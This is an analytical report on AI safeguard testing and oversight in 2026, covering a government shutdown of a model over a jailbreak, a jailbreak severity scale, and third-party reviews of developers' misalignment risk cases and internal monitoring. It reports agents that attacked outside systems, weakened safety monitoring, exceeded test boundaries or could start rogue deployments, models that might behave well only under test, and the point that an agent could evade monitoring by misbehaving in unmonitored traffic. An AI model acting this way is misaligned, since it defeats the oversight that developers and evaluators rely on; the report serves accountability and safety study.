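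Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tasks, but it is short for testing safeguards. It would allow about four rounds of attack and repair at the weekly pace of UK AISI's work with OpenAI. That project had run for about three months when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can be more useful than single tests before a launch.

Funding also limits the work. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, even though most of the developers it tests are based in the United States. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a US senator's June appeal to the administration, argued that more research from CAISI would help American companies compete.

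Some also doubt CAISI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which side is right if CAISI isn't publishing its results.

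### Whether secrecy is the price of access

Developers have good reasons to insist on confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers unprotected models and details of how their safeguards worked, and Anthropic also gave them a list of known weaknesses. Criminals and competitors would find all of this useful. Because the tests are voluntary, a company that expected a tester to publish such material could refuse to provide it. The testers would then have to work without it and would probably find less. UK AISI said that its evaluations had benefited from this non-public access, and the June order offers nondisclosure terms to companies that take part.

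As with the bounties, this is a better argument for keeping methods secret than for keeping results secret. The 2025 accounts described the kinds of weakness the testers had found and, for ChatGPT agent, how quickly OpenAI had fixed them. Both companies kept cooperating afterwards. A government could similarly publish how many days it tested a model, how many hours its experts needed to break the safeguards, and whether the developer made repairs before release.

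The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the US government crashes vehicles and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect because attackers might use a poor safeguard rating to decide which model to try first, whereas a poor crash rating doesn't help anyone cause an accident. But attackers can already get some of that information. In a July 2026 study, FAR.AI named the models in which it had found universal jailbreaks and estimated what each jailbreak cost to find.

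Classified tests are harder to open to outside scrutiny because the questions may reveal what a government knows about weapons or cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres have staff who already work with classified material, and they don't depend on money from the developers. An extra check would take time, which could be a problem if the whole review must finish within 30 days.

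## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut the model down for everyone. It brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the method worked but considered it minor. There was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity that could settle the disagreement. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating severity.

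### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards were the strongest the company had put on a model. Only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, received access to Mythos. The 30-day retention rule took effect the same day.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, but they found narrower ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, which reports that UK AISI built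 a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

Anthropic had told the government several times when it planned to release Fable, and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

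Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

The government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Under US law, giving such technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

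Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations, which was easier to control than a public release because Anthropic knew who the users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

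### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

The government thought Anthropic had been careless. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to do one or the other and that he had refused.

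Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. That evening, it said it had seen the technique find only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests of this claim, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

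Anthropic's first statement didn't mention the exploit code. In July, the company published a list of what Fable's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development. The exploit code in Amazon's report was therefore a failure of the safeguards, even if the exploit was easy.

Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty specialist who runs Luta Security, to review the report. She told Axios that the government had reacted much more strongly than the report justified. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask, and that AI models need to be able to answer them. According to Techzine, she also said that no jailbreak had occurred.

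About 100 security professionals, including staff from Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) quotes their argument that models of Mythos's class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good at these tasks". The signatories knew a lot about what other models could do, but Moussouris, who was reviewing Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said no other outside expert had read it. The letter is therefore weak evidence about the report's contents.

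The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* made the best case for the government. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the public version might be nearly as dangerous. Governments intervene when other technologies pose foreseeable risks of that size.

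This argument concerns what the technique could have unlocked, whereas Anthropic tested what it did unlock. Suppose Amazon's researchers tried their technique on ten easy flaws and Fable found all ten. If a weaker model finds the same ten, those flaws were ordinary, but the technique might still have worked on an eleventh flaw that only Fable could find, which is the one a capable attacker would want. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's description supports this. Testing the technique on difficult flaws would provide much better evidence, but no such test appears to have been published.

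An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. That helps explain why Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 didn't persuade the government at first, since officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards.

### What the public still can't check

The main missing source is Amazon's report, which still doesn't appear to be public. In June, the Security Conversations podcast episode *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess* included a segment on why nobody had published it. Amazon said it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments about security risks.

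It is also unclear why Amazon tested Fable's safeguards and when it first told Anthropic about the results. The timing matters because the government blames Anthropic for not acting, and Anthropic would have much less of an excuse if it had known about the problem for two days than if it had learned of it that morning.

We don't know what the other companies told the government either. Axios reported only that they had called, whereas CNAS wrote that several of them had also jailbroken the model. If they had found different jailbreaks, we could learn less about the overall risk from Anthropic's tests of the jailbreak in Amazon's report. The Executive Brief also relayed a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence there was for this suspicion.

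Anthropic said the order contained no specific explanation, and the government doesn't seem to have published a technical assessment since. The closest thing is Anthropic's statement in its announcement that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI wasn't publishing its evaluations, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so if that summary is fair, part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered too weak.

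Politics may also have played a part. Kahn reported that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her might have made the dispute worse. Politics would be a poor reason to restrict a model, but a single anonymous remark isn't enough to show that it was the reason.

### What changed when Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

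When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so someone who tries the technique now may still find them with the weaker model. If Anthropic is right that the finding was minor, the fix made little difference to security and made programmers' work harder. The new classifier is more useful if the technique could also have exposed vulnerabilities that only Fable can find.

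Moussouris thought this kind of weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests Anthropic could block the particular technique, but the extra false alarms support her point about making the model worse for defenders.

Anthropic also set up a team to watch the main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and opened its unpaid HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the programme's terms are looser than those of the biology bounty because of outside pressure after the shutdown rather than a difference in risk.

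Anthropic made several promises to the government in addition to early access for testers:

- It will assign technical staff to work with government evaluators during tests.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will show the government its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

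The promise to report jailbreaks quickly is the most relevant to what went wrong in June, when the government heard about the problem from Amazon. The announcement doesn't give a deadline or specify how serious a jailbreak must be to require a report. Early testing might not have prevented the shutdown, because the US government had helped test Fable before its release.

When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No law requires government approval before a model is released. But an official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s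 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic had said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. This is probably true if, as Anthropic says, narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard now in use. A workable rule has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from the rest.

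### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into networks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
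| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

"Dual-use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do. The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that Anthropic blocks. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and did so before the launch rather than in response to the government. Users were already complaining, and the open letter joked about how aggressive the protections were.

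To illustrate the margin with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and harmful ones nearly always score above 60. If Anthropic blocked only requests above 60, a disguise that lowered the score by 25 points would get a harmful request through at 45 instead of 70. If Anthropic blocked everything above 30, that request would still be blocked. The same disguise would still work for a fairly harmless request, lowering its score from 45 to 20.

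Getting that harmless request through is technically a jailbreak, though it gives an attacker very little. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks minor and classifies all those reported for Fable by the end of June this way. A wide margin makes these reports more common because it blocks more harmless requests. An official who hears only that someone has bypassed a dangerous model's safeguards can't tell whether the jailbreak is minor.

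### Why "narrow" is less reassuring for hacking

Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks more serious than minor ones, and universal jailbreaks the most serious. Its defence of Fable in June relied heavily on the fact that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI didn't find one in its July tests either.

This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards were strong, but a narrow jailbreak could still let a hacker do a lot of damage. Unlike a novice building a biological weapon, an attacker who already knows how to break into networks may need the model for only one step, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program.

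CNAS calls a jailbreak non-universal if it works for only one or a few prompts, and universal if it works across many different requests. A jailbreak that works for fifteen related hacking tasks doesn't fit easily into either group. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable might be such a case, since it worked in long agent tasks but Anthropic didn't count it as universal.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

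| Axis | A high score means | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts | Widely available tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works almost at once, with little skill in prompting | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
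| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization is about skill at using AI models. For example, a jailbreak could give experts a powerful new tool that only an unusually good prompter could operate. The capability score also falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to identify the parts that work.

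The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one, so a disagreement about a single level could matter a great deal.

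Graders may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if the developer couldn't fix a jailbreak soon, if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with another, or if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, which covers the case of the hacker who needs only one step.

### The same output in 2021 and today

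Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over many of the world's servers. In its hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw before anyone else knows about it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak gets a severe rating.

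If someone jailbroke a model today and got the same output, the capability gain would be zero because the flaw is public and every security scanner detects it. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

It makes sense to measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do, since blocking information that anyone can get protects nobody. By that measure, Amazon's finding would probably score zero, because weaker models could find the same flaws. The scale would have supported Anthropic's side of the June dispute, which isn't surprising given who drafted it. The scale also shares the weakness of Anthropic's tests. If graders look only at the flaws a researcher happened to find, they may miss what the technique could find in other software.

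### Who sets the score

The rule against lowering a score limits a developer's discretion less than it seems to, because it applies only after someone has scored the four axes, and those scores are also judgements. A developer that wants a low result can score the capability gain as zero, and then no higher minimum applies.

Developers have good reason to want low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. A high score may also commit the company to expensive work. Anthropic says it will start on preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

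People who report jailbreaks can instead benefit from a high severity score. A researcher gets more credit for a critical jailbreak than for an informational one, and a competitor might welcome a high score for a rival's model. The scale could help by requiring each side to say which axis it disagrees about.

The baseline for capability gain is harder to settle. Anthropic includes "publicly deployed resources" in its comparison, and used its own Opus 4.8 as one of the comparison models for Amazon's finding. A developer's earlier releases can therefore lower the score of a jailbreak of its next model, and each new model from any company raises the baseline for all of them. If several companies released models that could find a certain kind of dangerous flaw, each could argue that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing, although together they had made the attack much easier.

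It is also unclear whether existing tools include jailbroken versions of rivals' models or only those models as they normally behave. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with few resources. If jailbroken versions count, the company with the weakest safeguards would partly set the standard for the rest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want somebody other than the developer to apply it. They suggest that, until that happens, researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could override the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the override in published statistics. Outsiders could then notice if a company regularly gave low scores, even if they never saw the jailbreaks.

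### CNAS's proposal and the November framework

In a paper published on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a permanent process for grading jailbreak reports. The agencies would reproduce each attack, try variations of it and test it on models from across the industry. Trying variations would help show how far a technique works beyond the original examples, which Anthropic's tests left open. The agencies would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

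CNAS has its own four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable became much more useful to an attacker when it was extended from single exchanges to agent tasks, and a depth score would record that change directly.

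The government would then match its response to the result. It could ask for a patch or for broader changes to the safeguards, limit the model to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. The intermediate steps would have been useful in June, when the government went straight to a measure that ended public access.

Government grading has its own problems. The administration was a party to the June dispute and would have been grading a jailbreak it had already called a national security threat. CAISI has little money. The NSA does much of its work in secret, so a company that disagreed with a score might not be able to see the evidence behind it.

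Industry has begun developing a common scale for jailbreak severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argued that companies need a standard way to describe the severity of a problem they will never fully solve. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, does this for ordinary software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system for jailbreaks in November. It grades them by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include the companies whose models are being jailbroken. If they score their own cases, the results will be easier to compare, but outsiders will still have to trust the scores.

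## METR's review of Anthropic and OpenAI's embedded assessors

Government testers and bug bounty participants mostly examine models that have been released or soon will be. But developers also run their strongest models as agents inside the company, often long before release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private research groups examine how they monitor this internal use.

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the quality of the safeguards. About four weeks later, OpenAI announced that staff from METR and three other groups would work inside the company.

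### What Anthropic claimed

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor while working as a programmer. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of such behaviour leading to a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low" in February, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes.

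Anthropic's case has eight main claims. One is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed). Another is that hidden misalignment affecting a model's general behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic also expected its safeguards to prevent most harm if it was wrong about a model's goals.

Anthropic thought its safeguards were "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment was already known or appeared only in certain situations. In the worst case, where the misalignment was both hidden and pervasive, it thought they were only "somewhat likely" to do so.

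Anthropic supported its conclusion that hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them makes the case stronger only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass Anthropic's assessment. The earlier models that make Anthropic more confident about the current ones could have passed in the same way. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its case.

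### What METR could see

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public one. They could therefore check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but couldn't search its systems for evidence it had left out.

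Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, mostly to wording, and didn't change any conclusions before publication.

An earlier review shows more clearly how METR tests this kind of reasoning. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing could have affected the answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

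METR then looked for ways the model could be dangerous that the argument had missed. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation of research, but a model could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work.

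### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR reached a similar verdict in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that the methods in the report would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

METR's reliance on limited capability matters because capability changes faster than the rest of the argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned. If it is, there is a 2% chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. The overall risk is 0.1%.

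If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises 20-fold, to 2%. To bring it back to 0.1%, Anthropic would need safeguards that fail only 2.5% of the time instead of 50%. A "low" rating that depends on weak models is therefore little evidence of whether the company is ready for stronger ones.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested whether internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

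### The examples the public didn't see

METR had particular doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them. A detailed account of what its monitors miss could help hackers, and could also help a future model avoid detection if the text ended up in its training data. But withholding them made the public version more reassuring than the internal one. Even a careful reader of all 186 public pages would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked, and would have had no way to correct the mistake.

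The public version did include bad news. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring. These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, since a company that wanted only to look good could have left them out, but they didn't give readers the same picture that METR had.

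Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the review, but it had already agreed to give METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. METR had agreed to the October review before these terms existed.

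### What more access changed

METR published two more documents about Anthropic on 5 November, both based on extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more specific than METR had been able to express in May, and Anthropic can act on it.

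The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

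| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company controlled | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning and other private information | Redactions of its own information, and the option to leave without public notice | Small rogue deployments were plausible, but not highly robust ones |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument, 20 October | The internal risk report | Redactions and a veto, neither of which it used | Risk was probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
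| Anthropic's automated research argument, 5 November | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Redactions | Risk was low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than redacting evidence without saying so. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Experts outside the two organisations might interpret it differently, but they can't examine it.

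Under Anthropic's new terms, the company can no longer stop METR from announcing an unwelcome conclusion, but it can still remove most of the reasons METR gives for it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Outside testers have traditionally examined the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training and using a model internally. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending prompts to the model.

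Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and other companies' agents broke into outside systems. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. In August, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo concluded that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack.

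In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their work focuses on models during training and internal use.

| Assessor | What it is examining | Planned access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees |
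| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during training, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |

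Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that outsiders try to disprove them. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal it if they did. One clear counterexample in OpenAI's logs would disprove the claim about internal use, but finding none would support it only as far as the logs were complete.

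Goodfire's role is less independent. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will also publish some (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but the public won't learn much from it about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

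OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring. As of early December, the new programme had only recently begun, and none of the four organisations appeared to have published findings from it.

### Who can talk to the assessors

Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

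Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An engineer worried about a faulty monitor may be reluctant to raise it on those terms, even though Apollo might need to hear from that engineer. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

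There are security reasons for limiting assessors' access. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a hacking test. Having assessors work on site with company equipment should reduce that danger, but this security concern doesn't explain why they can't read Slack.

### Pay, conflicts and disputes

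An assessor may go easy on a company that pays it or might hire its staff. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can check for security problems and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally prevent people from moving between an assessor and the company it assesses until a set time has passed. Disclosure also matters for whole organisations, such as Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

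Assessors who take no money from a company still depend on it for future access. After its four-company pilot, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it challenged, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These choices don't make METR's conclusions wrong, but such a report may omit embarrassing things the evaluator saw.

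If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. This is a useful check on individual managers, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce cannot appeal to anyone outside the organisation. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

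### What the assessors can publish

OpenAI has loosened its terms since November 2025, when its standard contract required written approval before an assessor published anything and made the contract's terms confidential. Transluce now has editorial control over its report and has already publicly described its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

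Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the programme is meant to examine internal use. If Transluce finds that a released model deceives its users 1% of the time and an internal model does so 10% of the time, the public will learn only the first figure. The Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will still get the complete findings.

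Apollo Research plans to publish two reports. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer said that a monitor had stopped working for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation or other evidence, perhaps from the logs. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also lets OpenAI keep a true but undocumented fact out of the report, though Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its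 conclusions.

### How an outsider can judge monitoring

People outside Anthropic and OpenAI can ask for a few numbers to judge how well each company's monitoring works. The most basic is coverage, the share of agents' activity that is monitored at all.

For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks inside OpenAI in the summer with access to its code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. METR estimated that the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The researchers also found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked.

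Incomplete coverage limits how much misbehaviour the monitor can catch. If it catches 90% of misbehaviour in the activity it covers, it catches between 68% and 85% of all misbehaviour at those levels of coverage, assuming agents misbehave equally often in monitored and unmonitored activity. An agent that knows which activity is unmonitored could evade the monitor by misbehaving only there. METR's estimate covers the period up to and including 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system, so coverage may now be higher.

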